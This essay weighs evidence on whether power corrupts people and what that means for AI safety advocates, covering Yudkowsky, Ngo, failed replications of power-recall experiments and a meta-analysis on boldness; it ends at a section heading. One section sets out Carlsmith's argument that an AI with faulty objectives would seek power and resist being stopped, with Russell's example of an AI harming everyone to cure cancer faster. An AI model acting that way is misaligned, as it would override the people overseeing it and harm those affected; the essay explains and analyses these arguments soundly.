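# Does power change the people who hold it? The evidence, and what it implies for AI safety advocates

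## Why people ask whether power would change AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates work to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do, above all the risk that humans lose control of it. Some study how to make AI systems behave as intended. Others fund that research, draft policy, campaign in public or found AI companies. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the kinds of organisation involved: non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, government institutes in Britain and the United States, grantmakers such as the Future of Life Institute, university centres, and the companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which build AI systems themselves.

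Many AI safety advocates fear that AI systems will seek power. Some of these advocates are themselves gaining power through money to give away, posts in government and control of AI companies. Critics and some advocates have therefore asked whether power would change them. The suspicion is much older than AI. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The question matters here because advocates could plan to gain influence first and use it for safety later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has objected to this plan. It depends on advocates having good aims and keeping them once they gain power, so if power changes their aims, the plan can fail even when everyone who adopts it means well.

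Here, power means control over resources or outcomes that other people care about. In *How Power Affects People*, Ana Guinote (2016) sorts psychologists' definitions into three groups: the ability to influence another person, control over outcomes that the person values, and a role that a group gives its leader to serve the group's purposes. Control over outcomes suits this subject best because it does not depend on whether anybody obeys. A funder who can end a laboratory's grant has power over its staff even if she never asks them for anything. Having power is different from feeling powerful, and many experiments change only the feeling.

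Value drift is a gradual change in a person's or group's aims that their earlier selves would not have endorsed. For example, a researcher might join a company to slow down a dangerous product and end up caring mainly about its sales. Dropping a theory because new results refute it is not value drift, because the researcher would have approved of that change beforehand. Mission drift is an organisation's movement away from its stated purpose, whatever the cause. It can happen without value drift, for instance when founders retire and their successors want something else.

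### Four explanations for bad conduct

Suppose a restaurant owner puts a waiter, Dana, in charge of the weekly rota. Six months later, Dana works every Friday evening, when tips are best, and the other waiters share the slow Mondays. They say that power has gone to his head.

They may be right. Perhaps Dana shared the Fridays out fairly at first and meant to continue, but after months of deciding for other people he stopped noticing their complaints and came to feel that the extra work had earned him the best shifts. This would be change, because holding power altered his goals, his judgement or his concern for others. A second possible explanation is selection, in which Dana always liked to get ahead of people and asked for the job for that reason, while his fairer colleagues did not bother. A third is disclosure, in which he would have taken every Friday years ago if anyone had let him,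 and the rota gave him the chance. The fourth is incentives. The owner may pay whoever runs the rota a bonus on Friday's takings, and since Dana is the quickest waiter, almost anyone in his position would put himself down for Fridays.

Selection concerns who gets the post, and disclosure concerns what the post lets that person do. Both accounts could be true of Dana at once, but they lead to different expectations.

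| Explanation | Dana before he had the rota | If the owner had chosen the manager by lot | After Dana gives the rota back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Fair, and sincerely so | Most managers grow less fair over time | Some of the unfairness may last |
| Selection | Keener than the others to get ahead | Managers behave no worse than the staff as a whole would | He is still keen to get ahead |
| Disclosure | Inclined to take more, but unable to | Grasping managers take the Fridays and fair ones share them | He stops, because he no longer can |
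| Incentives | Much like everyone else | Nearly every manager takes the Fridays | He stops, because the bonus has gone |

Neither watching Dana for a few months nor reading a politician's biography would settle whether power changes people. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* gives the example of Recep Tayyip Erdogan, who in many Turks' eyes turned from a man of the people into a tyrant. The office may have changed him, as an admirer of Acton would say, but he also chose to seek it and may have wanted all along to do what he later did. He also faced mass protests and an attempted coup, which would have given any ruler a reason to crack down.

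Assigning power at random rules out selection, the possibility that people who gain power already differ from those who don't. To tell whether power changes people or reveals their character, researchers also need to know what those people were like beforehand. If power reveals character, generous people should become more generous with it and selfish people more selfish, whereas if it generally corrupts, most people should change in the same direction. To test for the effect of incentives, researchers need to keep the same people in their posts and change what they are rewarded for.

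Kyoo-Hwa Kim and Ana Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, used several of these tools in five studies with 1,366 people. In one study, 179 employees in Europe threw a virtual die five times and reported the total. A total of 14 or more would qualify them for a well-paid further study, but Kim and Guinote had rigged the die so that the throws added up to 12. Anyone who reported 14 had therefore lied, and 63 people did. Supervisors were more likely to lie, and they also scored higher on dominance, the tendency to be forceful and insist on one's own way. When the analysis accounted for dominance, rank no longer predicted lying at the usual level of statistical significance, but dominance did.

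Kim and Guinote concluded that power may be linked to dishonesty because of the kind of person who rises, but their results are less decisive. The coefficient for rank shrank only from 0.36 to 0.30, and a sample of 179 is too small to distinguish a slightly smaller effect from none. Holding a senior post might also have made people more dominant. To rule that out, they measured the dominance of 141 students a week before randomly assigning them to roles with more or less power, then recorded how readily the students excused dishonest acts. In this experiment and a similar one, different kinds of power had inconsistent effects. So there is decent evidence that dominant people cheat more and are over-represented at the top, but little sign in these data that power by itself makes people dishonest.

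Many powerful people believe that power discloses character rather than changing it. A writer in the Star Tribune interviewed two dozen leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos, including current or former chief executives of Microsoft, Google and General Motors, and repeatedly heard that power accentuates the traits people already have. This is weak evidence, because people who have benefited from power have good reason to believe that it didn't change them. Nautilus reported an experiment that provides better evidence. Researchers prompted people to feel powerful and let them divide tasks with a partner. Those who kept score in their relationships gave more of the work to their partner, while those who thought of themselves as helpful took on more of it.

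Even so, character is only part of what power brings out. According to *Does power reveal people's true colors?*, a summary carried by the Association for Psychological Science, people with power follow whatever comes easily to mind, whether that is a true desire, a habit or a cue from their surroundings. Guinote takes a similar view in her review. She holds that power changes people by giving them energy, confidence and a narrower focus, but that it need not change how much their goals matter to them. The goals that become prominent are often those of the job. When researchers asked business managers in 15 countries about their aims, growth of the business consistently came first and its continuity second. If Guinote is right, a person who takes over an AI company to make AI safe should worry less about becoming greedy than about how quickly the company's growth will come to feel like the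 main goal.

### Sincerity as no safeguard: Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to argue that AI could destroy humanity, made an influential case for change in October 2008. It is an argument from evolution:

1. Among human ancestors, a man who gained power and used it to take more wives, and more meat for his children, left more descendants than a man who did not.
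2. Nobody would have backed a candidate who announced this plan. Lying about it was risky as well, because people are imperfect liars.
3. A man who honestly believed that the present chief was corrupt, and that the tribe needed someone better, had nothing to hide. Natural selection could therefore favour sincere revolutionaries.
4. It could also favour dispositions that lie dormant until power arrives. The revolutionary then finds power sweet, feels that his labours deserve some reward, and thinks his own children more deserving than other people's.
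5. He never planned any of this. Had he searched his motives on the eve of the revolution, he would have found nothing to worry about.

Neither an observer nor the revolutionary himself can therefore predict much about his conduct in power from his sincerity beforehand. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the human brain as "corrupted hardware". Yudkowsky argues that evolution built the brain to make a person think the group would benefit if he took charge, so he should discount that thought. His rule is "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe." Because the rule forbids only cheating, a safety advocate who wins an election or raises money openly does not break it.

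Yudkowsky thought the temptation could be resisted. He described realising, after a journalist had treated him unfairly, that he could publish a one-sided account and nobody would challenge him on it. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, which he recognised and let pass. He advises anyone who has resisted the temptation to look for strategies that avoid seizing power, because having resisted it once is weak justification for ruling.

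On Yudkowsky's account, nearly everyone has these dispositions all along, but power still changes the young revolutionary because he does not at first want the things he later takes. If he had already wanted them and lacked only the opportunity, power would merely have revealed his character.

The argument is weak evidence because it offers a mechanism but no data, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that readers might call it a just-so story. He also noted that hunter-gatherer bands appear to have been fairly egalitarian, which would leave few chiefs for natural selection to act on. Guinote cites a review of 150 years of ethnographic accounts that found power structures in small foraging societies, where they helped to keep the peace and organise rituals. This gives Yudkowsky's argument some support, but leaders who settle quarrels are very different from leaders who seize control and have more children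 than their neighbours.

Readers of the 2008 argument also objected that it does not fit the worst cases. By their account, Hitler and Stalin used their nearly unlimited power to get more power and to persecute supposed enemies, and showed little of the self-indulgence one would expect from an evolved appetite for wives and meat. One reader wondered whether Stalin, before he held any office, would already have agreed that preserving communism was worth sending opponents to camps. If so, power only let him act on values he already had. A 2012 post on the economics site Econlib goes further and describes Robespierre, Lenin, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot as unusually incorruptible. It argues that corruption weakens whatever a government is trying to do, and so saves lives under a murderous government, because corrupt officials can be bribed.

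The post rests on one writer's reading of history, and a handful of notorious dictators is not a representative sample of rulers. But the objection raises a danger that Yudkowsky's argument leaves aside, which is that a sincere person with mistaken aims may gain power and do more harm because he does not change. Another reader noted that selection can work on doctrines as well as on people. If a doctrine justifies any means by a distant payoff, its followers have reason to gather power now and do good later, so they tend to end up with power. That reader thought the danger especially great for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and greater still when consequentialists weigh threats to humanity's survival, as many safety advocates do.

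### Ngo on structural power-seeking

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) shifted the discussion from advocates' psychology to their methods. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, made three claims.

Ngo first claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", by which he means that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples are raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control which values AI systems acquire, favoring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, keeping research and models unreleased, and recruiting students, including some still in high school. He accepts that getting anything done requires some of this, but thinks the safety community does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members reason about consequences,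 feel that time is short and focus on elites. He calls these claims "descriptions rather than judgments" and says the strategies may be right.

Next, he argues that others resist people who gather power, whatever reasons those people give. Outsiders cannot easily check a stated motive, and selfless and self-interested people often take the same steps, so outsiders judge a proposal partly by who would gain power. The reactions he lists include attacks on billionaire philanthropy, complaints about whose values AI would follow, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI development.

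His third claim is that the stakes will rise. As more people come to see control over AI as an important kind of power, those best at winning power struggles will compete for it, and safety advocates will find it harder to succeed with strategies that rely on power.

Ngo recommends two remedies. The first is legitimacy, which means informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. The second is competence, which means caring less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they can respond sensibly to confusing events. In a later addition, he warned against people believing they must personally "ensure" a good outcome, because someone who believes this will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan, provoke resistance, and then try to control them harder.

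Many readers disagreed. One imagined a woman named Alice who goes to a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy, and said most people would find it ridiculous to call this power-seeking. If the label covers Alice, it covers all advocacy. Ngo answered that one event means nothing, but pitching oneself to powerful people at every opportunity is a pattern, just as a million grains of sand make a heap though one grain does not. That is a fair reply about extreme cases, but it makes power-seeking a matter of degree, and Ngo had not measured the degree. When another reader asked whether the safety community sought power more than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society did, he said he was not sure, and pointed to features that set the community apart. Other readers found it odd for an employee of OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than any campaign group, to accuse the company's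 critics of seeking power.

Ngo and a critic also disagreed about plans in which somebody uses a controllable AI to stop everyone else from building a more dangerous one. Ngo counted any such plan as a bid for power by normal standards. The critic replied that a person who asks the United States government to do this gains almost nothing for himself. The distinction hardly matters for Ngo's purposes, since opponents may fight the proposal either way, but it matters a good deal for the question of corruption, because power that passes to a government cannot corrupt the campaigner who asked for it.

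The most serious reply was that avoiding power may mean giving up the goal. One commenter did not expect legitimacy or general competence to help much, and thought that people with a rare combination of views and abilities would have to hold power, preferably with constraints on its later use agreed as they gained it. Will Aldred, in the comments on Ngo's post, suggested that advocates might get better at winning power struggles, though he conceded that this would be uncooperative. Ngo suspected a bias. He thought that taking power looks like a measured response to people who expect disaster, and that people are especially prone to overrate such plans. Yudkowsky similarly warned that a bid for power can seem righteous to the person making it. Ngo's suspicion does not refute the commenter, since a measured response sometimes does require power. A later reviewer found Ngo's post much less useful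 than people had thought in 2024, arguing that AI safety would polarise American politics as soon as voters noticed it, however cooperative its advocates were.

Ngo's account gives reason to think that advocates are trying to gain power and that outsiders cannot infer their motives from their actions. He does not address whether power would change those motives.

### The argument about AI and the argument about people

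When people who warn about power-seeking AI seek power themselves, others may say that they resemble what they fear. This comparison treats two arguments with different structures as one.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the standard argument about AI. Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. An AI system that plans ahead and understands its situation will often have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. If its objectives are faulty, it will use the power badly and resist attempts to stop it. The argument doesn't require the objectives to change. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad quotes, a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Still pursuing that goal, it gives tumours to every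 living person so that it can run its trials sooner.

Yudkowsky's argument about people is that power changes their goals. The revolutionary wants to help the tribe, gains power, and then wants other things. Yudkowsky kept this argument separate from his argument about AI. He regards corruption by power as a specific biological adaptation, and in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* he writes that power could no more corrupt a Friendly AI, his term for a well-designed and benevolent one, than make it "bleed red blood."

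The charge of mirroring can mean two things. It may mean that advocates pursue power because power would help them reach their goals. Ngo's examples support this, but the same is true of trade unions, churches and anyone else with an ambitious programme. It may also mean that the likeness is alarming, but that would require the advocates to have faulty goals or to care too little about the people they override. Thorstad makes a similar point against the argument about AI. He writes that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An advocate may have the same scruples. That depends on her present values, which cannot be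 inferred from a theory of how power corrupts people.

The charge may instead mean that advocates will start out with good intentions and later go bad. This differs from the standard AI argument, in which the AI does not go bad over time. Evidence that office corrupts politicians would then not be evidence about AI systems, and proof that AI systems seek power would not show whether a grantmaker will still want the same things in ten years.

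The closest human parallel to Carlsmith's AI is the incorruptible fanatic from the readers' objection, who gains great power and lets nothing divert him from his fixed goals. He would pass a test for value drift. Only people who can refuse his orders or remove him from his post can protect against him, and they need that ability before anyone knows whether his goals are good.

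## Empathy and perspective-taking: a famous experiment and its replications

A leader can keep his goals and still do harm if he stops noticing what other people know, want and feel. A minister who wants to help the poor, for example, may no longer notice when his programme is hurting them. Two abilities would protect against this. Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to somebody else, and empathy means understanding or sharing what somebody else feels. The best-known evidence that power weakens both comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, which Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld published in 2006.

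Their method was power recall. Some participants write about a time when they had power over another person. The others write about a time when somebody had power over them or, in some versions, about what they did the day before. Researchers assign the essays at random, which rules out selection. Nobody gains any actual power, but researchers assume that the memory brings back the state of mind that went with it. The task takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, which helps to explain its popularity. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments on power up to 2015. More than half of the manipulations relied on priming, which means calling power to mind through a memory, an imagined scene or a role-play.

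### The 2006 experiments

In the first experiment, 57 students did the recall task and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Some drew it as if reading it from inside their heads, which made it backwards to anyone facing them. Among students who had remembered having power, 33 per cent drew it this way, compared with 12 per cent of those who had remembered lacking it. Galinsky and his colleagues concluded that power makes people less inclined to take another person's viewpoint. But only about a dozen of the 57 students drew a backwards E.

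The next experiment tested whether people allow for what others do not know. Forty-two students imagined a bad dinner at a fancy restaurant recommended by a colleague's friend. In the scenario, the colleague then e-mailed the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. The students rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend. The average rating was 3.74 among those who had remembered having power and 4.84 among those who had remembered lacking it. The high-power group had apparently forgotten that the friend did not share their knowledge. A variant of this experiment found a difference in the same direction.

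Galinsky's team also asked students to name the emotions in photographs of faces. Students who had remembered having power made more mistakes than students who had written about the previous day. Of these experiments, only this one had a neutral comparison group, so only it could show an effect of power itself. The forehead and e-mail experiments compared power with powerlessness, and the gap they found could have arisen because people who have just remembered being powerless think harder about other minds.

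To compare results from tasks with different scales, psychologists convert them into an effect size. The most common one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. In the e-mail experiment, the averages differed by 4.84 − 3.74 = 1.10 points. The standard deviations were 1.54 and 1.30, which combine to about 1.43, so d = 1.10 / 1.43 = 0.77. If one student were picked at random from each group, the high-power student would give the lower rating about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if power made no difference. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

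An effect size from 42 people is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.12 to 1.41. Statistically significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true effect. With about 21 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly d = 0.6 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of this size could have detected it only by overestimating it about threefold or more.

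### The retest in Many Labs 3

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the e-mail experiment with 2,969 people, about seventy times the original number. They recruited students at 20 sites in the United States and Canada, along with a sample of American adults online. They mainly wanted to know whether psychological results change between the start and the end of a semester, and this was one of ten findings they tried to repeat. They had not singled it out because they doubted it. Their procedure was to ask the original researchers for materials and advice, and they thanked Galinsky and Inesi for their help.

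The effect disappeared. On average, people who had remembered having power rated the e-mail's apparent sincerity at 3.75, and people who had remembered lacking it rated it at 3.80. The difference was d = 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. If you picked one person at random from each group, their ratings would be in the expected order about 51 per cent of the time. Even the top of the interval is about an eighth of the original estimate.

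People who had remembered having power averaged almost exactly the same score in both experiments, but people who had remembered lacking power averaged 4.84 in the original and 3.80 in the retest. Comparing averages between different samples is rough, but the famous gap seems to have come from unusually high ratings by the about 21 students in the original's powerless group.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the failure, because the same participants showed a strong Stroop effect (d = 0.88), meaning that they were slower to name the colour of a word such as "red" when its letters were blue. The length of the essays did not matter either, although people who wrote more had presumably put more into recalling the memory. Ebersole and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in about 95 per cent of the samples.

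*Many Labs 3* did not repeat the forehead experiment or the one with faces. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists it as the only retest of the 2006 paper, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. The remaining experiments used the same recall method, so the failed retest makes them less credible without refuting them. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023), a literature review, reports that power makes people worse at reading emotional expressions but does not mention the failed retest. It also repeats the claim that standing in a powerful pose lowers the stress hormone cortisol, although Khademi and colleagues cite replications that found no such effect.

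### Whether recall makes people feel powerful

A retest can fail because power does not affect the outcome, or because writing an essay did not make people feel powerful. Either could explain the results of *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues, 2015), which tested a claim that remembering having power improves people's golf. The effect in the original experiment was d = 0.71. The replications included two golf experiments, two online experiments in which people traced a drawing as if in a mirror, and one experiment with a word-search puzzle. Across the four golf and tracing experiments, with 603 people, the effect was d = 0.09, and the confidence interval included zero.

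In their first golf experiment, two raters who did not know which group each of the 73 students belonged to scored the essays for power from 1 to 8. The power essays averaged 5.43 and the ordinary ones 1.25. But when the students rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the two groups averaged 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second golf experiment the students' own ratings did differ clearly, but the power group's lead in putting was still too small to rule out chance. A researcher using this method could therefore misjudge how powerful a student felt from how powerful the essay sounds.

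Experimenters may also produce effects unintentionally. In *The role of experimenter belief in social priming*, Thandiwe Gilder and Erin Heerey (2018) separately varied which power prompt participants received and which prompt the experimenter believed they had received. Across four experiments, the experimenter's belief changed participants' behaviour and the prompt did not. Participants also formed different impressions of the experimenter, who had probably treated them differently. This cannot explain every result, because no experimenter is in the room when people take part online. The first of the four experiments also used role-play rather than a written memory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results*. But the findings cast doubt on laboratory studies in which the experimenter knew who was supposed to feel powerful.

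Participants can also work out what researchers hope to find. Khademi and colleagues tested this with 1,632 people online, in a study whose hypothesis concerned willingness to take risks. Some participants did the recall task. Others took part in a lottery, either as an allocator, who had the real power to divide tickets among five receivers with no say, or as an observer, who watched. At the end, the researchers offered participants ten cents for picking the relationship under study from 18 options and asked which way it ran. After the recall task, 39 per cent guessed correctly, compared with 20 per cent after the lottery. Asking people how powerful they felt made the hypothesis easier to guess. The share who guessed it ranged from 7 per cent among people who did the lottery without that question to 46 per cent among those who did the recall task with it.

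The multiple-choice format probably helped people guess, since far fewer named power or risk when they could write whatever they liked. A correct guess also doesn't prove that anyone changed their answers to match it. But almost everyone has heard that power makes people self-centred, and a participant who has just written about being in charge may answer as she imagines a boss would. This can easily distort an experiment on empathy if the researchers simply ask people how much they care.

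### The reply that memories must come easily

In response to doubts about power recall, Galinsky and three other colleagues argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) that a memory of power makes people feel powerful only if it comes to mind easily. A person who struggles to think of an example may conclude that she is not very powerful. If participants in a retest found the task harder than the original participants had, the effect could vanish or reverse.

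They tested the idea in four online experiments, with 97, 146, 100 and 202 people. They measured confidence in the first and fourth, willingness to defy a landlord who wanted the tenant out quickly in the second, and willingness to break the speed limit when late in the third. In the first three, people also rated how easily the memory had come to mind. Remembering power went with more confidence, defiance and willingness to speed among people who found it easy to remember. It had no such effect among those who found it hard, and their results for defiance and speeding leaned the other way but were not statistically significant.

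These results do not restore confidence in the 2006 findings. None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking or empathy. In the experiments on defiance and speeding, the average effect of remembering power was too small to distinguish from zero, so researchers who ran the same task and compared the two groups would probably have reported a failure. Lammers and colleagues also measured the outcome before asking participants how easily the memory came, and people who already feel confident may be more likely to say it came easily.

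People who easily remember having power may also have had more of it. A manager can probably think of an example faster than a junior clerk can. An effect found only among people who remember easily might therefore reflect differences that existed before the experiment. Lammers and colleagues addressed this problem in their fourth experiment by telling some participants to list two memories and others to list eight, a harder task. They again found that ease mattered. This is their best evidence, but it concerns only confidence, and people given the harder task also spent more than twice as long on it and wrote more than twice as much.

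The explanation also requires that a large share of the nearly 3,000 people in *Many Labs 3* found the memories hard to recall. In Lammers and colleagues' first three experiments, participants rated the ease of remembering between 5 and 6 on average, where 7 meant very easy. Students might find it harder than those online workers did, and nobody measured ease in the retest, so the explanation remains possible. Researchers could settle the matter by repeating the e-mail experiment on a large scale and randomly varying how easy the memories are to recall. Until someone does, the simplest reading is that remembering power has little or no effect on that task.

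### Brain responses to other people

Brain measurements might avoid some of these problems, since participants cannot easily adjust them to please a researcher. Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi (2014), in *Power changes how the brain responds to others*, studied motor resonance, the tendency of similar brain networks to become active when a person acts and when she watches someone else act. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, participants wrote about having power, about lacking it or about the previous day, then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic stimulation to measure their brain responses. Those who had written about having power showed less resonance than those who had written about lacking it.

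Farwaha and Obhi found a similar effect in behaviour. People had to make one movement while watching another person make a different one. The other person's movement interfered less with those who had recalled having power, and also less with people from richer and better-educated backgrounds. Both results suggest that a sense of power makes people less responsive to what others are doing. But neither is strong evidence that power makes people indifferent to others, because watching a hand squeeze a ball is different from seeing someone in distress, and someone who ignores an irrelevant movement may simply be concentrating well.

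Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019) measured something closer to empathy in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*. They asked 38 students to remember either having power or lacking it, with 19 in each group. The students then looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Ma and colleagues expected power to weaken the early responses to pain. Painful pictures produced larger responses than harmless ones at some stages, but the difference was not reliably smaller in the high-power group at any of them. Students in that group also rated the pain slightly higher, at 5.94 compared with 5.60 on a nine-point scale, though this could be due to chance.

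With 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence that power doesn't affect empathy. But it adds to the doubts about recall. Raters again scored the power essays as much more powerful, but the correlation between those scores and the students' own sense of power was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

### A large effect in 2026

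*The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (Guo and Yun, 2026) reports an effect of power on empathy nearly twice as large as the one Galinsky's team found with the e-mail. In the first experiment, 146 Chinese undergraduates wrote about controlling others or about being under someone's control, then rated statements about their current feelings, such as how sensitive they were to other people's emotions. The high-power group averaged 4.14 out of 7 for empathy and the low-power group 5.33 (d = 1.45).

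The students also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people pair violent words with unpleasant ones. Both groups strongly associated violence with unpleasantness, but the association was weaker in the high-power group (d = 1.21). Guo and Yun's analysis suggested that lower empathy accounted for part of that difference. But they did not vary empathy independently, so they could not establish that it caused the change in attitudes.

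We should be suspicious of an effect this large from one short essay. The essay changed the students' sense of power by only d = 0.55. Its effect on empathy was more than twice as large, which would be surprising if feeling powerful were what reduced empathy. The students also answered questions about how powerful they felt just before the questions about empathy, and Khademi and colleagues found that such questions help people guess the hypothesis. Guessing explains the timed test less well, because reaction times are harder to control than ratings. The experiment also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether remembering power lowered empathy or remembering helplessness raised it.

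In their second experiment, Guo and Yun measured students' lasting tendency to feel concern for others, then gave them a word search containing terms such as "authority" or "helpless". After searching for power words, students who tended to feel less concern associated violence less strongly with unpleasantness. This result fits better with power revealing what people are like than with power changing people in general.

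### People who hold real rank

Other researchers have tested, without using essays, whether people of higher standing are worse at reading others. Ma and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between power and accuracy in reading emotions was only 0.07. The findings also depend on how standing is defined. On standard tests, people of higher social class have tended to judge other people's cues slightly more accurately, and people whom experimenters placed in a superior role have remembered more of what others said. People with dominant personalities do about as well as others overall, but those who are dominant in a responsible and considerate way tend to do better, while those who are aggressive tend to do worse.

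Some researchers still hold that power makes people less accurate at reading emotions. *How Social Power Affects the Processing of Angry Expressions* cites several experiments in which people with more power were worse at recognising emotions in faces and voices, and Tobore cites work in which people of lower social class judged feelings better. But selection could explain even a firm link between accuracy and class or rank. People who read others well may win promotion, and people who care little about others' feelings may find it easier to compete for it.

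The pooled evidence does suggest that people read others less accurately in face-to-face interactions when an experimenter has put them in charge, but problems of method make that result doubtful. One problem is that staff may hide their annoyance from a manager because she decides their pay. She will then misjudge them even if her ability to read people is as good as ever. A leader who does not know that people object can hurt them just as badly as one who does not care, but the remedy would be different. She would need people who can tell her the truth without risking their jobs, and empathy training would do little for her.

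### From minutes of memory to years of power

Suppose a researcher who cares about AI safety runs a large fund for ten years. Applicants praise her ideas, colleagues hesitate to bring her bad news, and she rarely has to ask anyone for anything. If her concern for others weakens, these are likely causes. None of them is present when a student spends a few minutes writing about the summer she supervised a children's camp. The student controls nobody's income, knows the exercise will soon be over, and has probably been on the weaker side of many relationships.

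Recall experiments can therefore test whether thinking about power briefly alters a person's responses. On the e-mail task, it apparently does not. That result removes a popular piece of evidence that power corrupts, but we can learn little from it about the head of the fund, whose empathy could decline slowly through habits that a short recall exercise would not create. She might also grow used to her position and feel less powerful after ten years than in her first week. To find out how holding power affects people over time, researchers would have to measure how well they understand others before they take up powerful posts and again years later, and compare them with similar people who narrowly missed the same posts.

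## Boldness and risk-taking: from the laboratory to chief executives and prime ministers

Power might affect how a leader judges danger as well as how she reads other people. Most research on this starts from approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They too define power by control over resources and punishments. They distinguish it from status, which is the respect others grant, and from dominance, which they use to mean behaviour aimed at getting power. A person can have any one of these without the others.

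The theory relies on two systems that psychologists use to explain motivation. The approach system responds to signs of reward and makes a person eager to pursue it. The inhibition system responds to signs of threat, interrupting what she is doing, putting her on guard and making her feel bad. In Guinote's summary, people with power are surrounded by rewards and opportunities, which keep the approach system active, while people without it meet more threats, punishments and constraints, which activate the inhibition system. The head of a large fund, for example, spends her days hearing about promising projects from people who hope to please her, and few of them could harm her. An applicant may reread the fund's e-mails, looking for signs of displeasure.

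Keltner and colleagues derived predictions about four aspects of a person's life:

| | People with more power | People with less power |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | More pleasant feelings | More unpleasant feelings |
| Attention | Drawn to rewards, and to how others could be useful | Drawn to threats, and to what others want |
| Thinking | Quick and automatic | Slow and deliberate |
| Behaviour | Freer, and more often socially inappropriate | More restrained |

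They expected the effects to depend on circumstances, such as whether the power was secure and whether its holder had to answer to anyone. In the terms used for Dana and the rota, this is a theory of change, because they thought power alters judgement. But the cause lies in the holder's surroundings, so the effect could fade when they change, and her goals could stay the same throughout.

### Pooling hundreds of studies

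In a meta-analysis, researchers search for every study of a question, convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving more weight to larger studies. The e-mail experiment on perspective-taking shows why the weighting matters. The effect was d = 0.77 in the original, with 42 people, and d = 0.03 in the retest, with 2,969. A plain average would be 0.40. Weighted by the number of people, the average is (0.77 × 42 + 0.03 × 2,969) / 3,011 = 0.04.

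Weighting helps much less when nobody has run a large retest. Journals more readily publish small studies with striking results than small studies that found nothing. If the null results go unpublished, the average effect in the published studies will be too high. Meta-analysts can look for signs of this publication bias, for instance by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, but they cannot fully correct for results they have never seen.

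*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis to test the theory's main predictions together. It combined 1,712 effect sizes from 432 manuscripts, covering 813 separate samples and 269,534 people, and concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. People with more power tended to attend to rewards, think automatically, feel good and act freely. People with less power tended to do the opposite, such as watching for threats and holding back, but these links were weaker. Power therefore seems to increase attention to rewards more than it reduces attention to threats.

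Sabey and colleagues also split the link between power and behaviour into parts explained by attention, thought and emotion, and emotion explained most of it. According to *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's own university, powerful people reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without power reported more fear, nervousness and distress. These differences plausibly explain risk-taking, since frightened people generally take fewer risks and think bad outcomes more likely.

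The finding also bears on a disagreement about the theory. Guinote accepts that power energises people, but thinks it makes them want their goals more strongly without necessarily making them feel better. Sabey and colleagues' result fits the original theory better, but this isn't certain, because pooled associations can't establish whether power improves mood. Somebody who has had a good month at work may feel both happier and more influential, and cheerful people may overrate their influence.

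Sabey told his university that "power is like caffeine" because it magnifies whatever is already there. This is the disclosure explanation, but his averages do not establish it. The meta-analysis found that people with more power were bolder on average. Pure magnification would make bold people bolder and timid people more timid, so the average might hardly change.

### Holding office and feeling powerful

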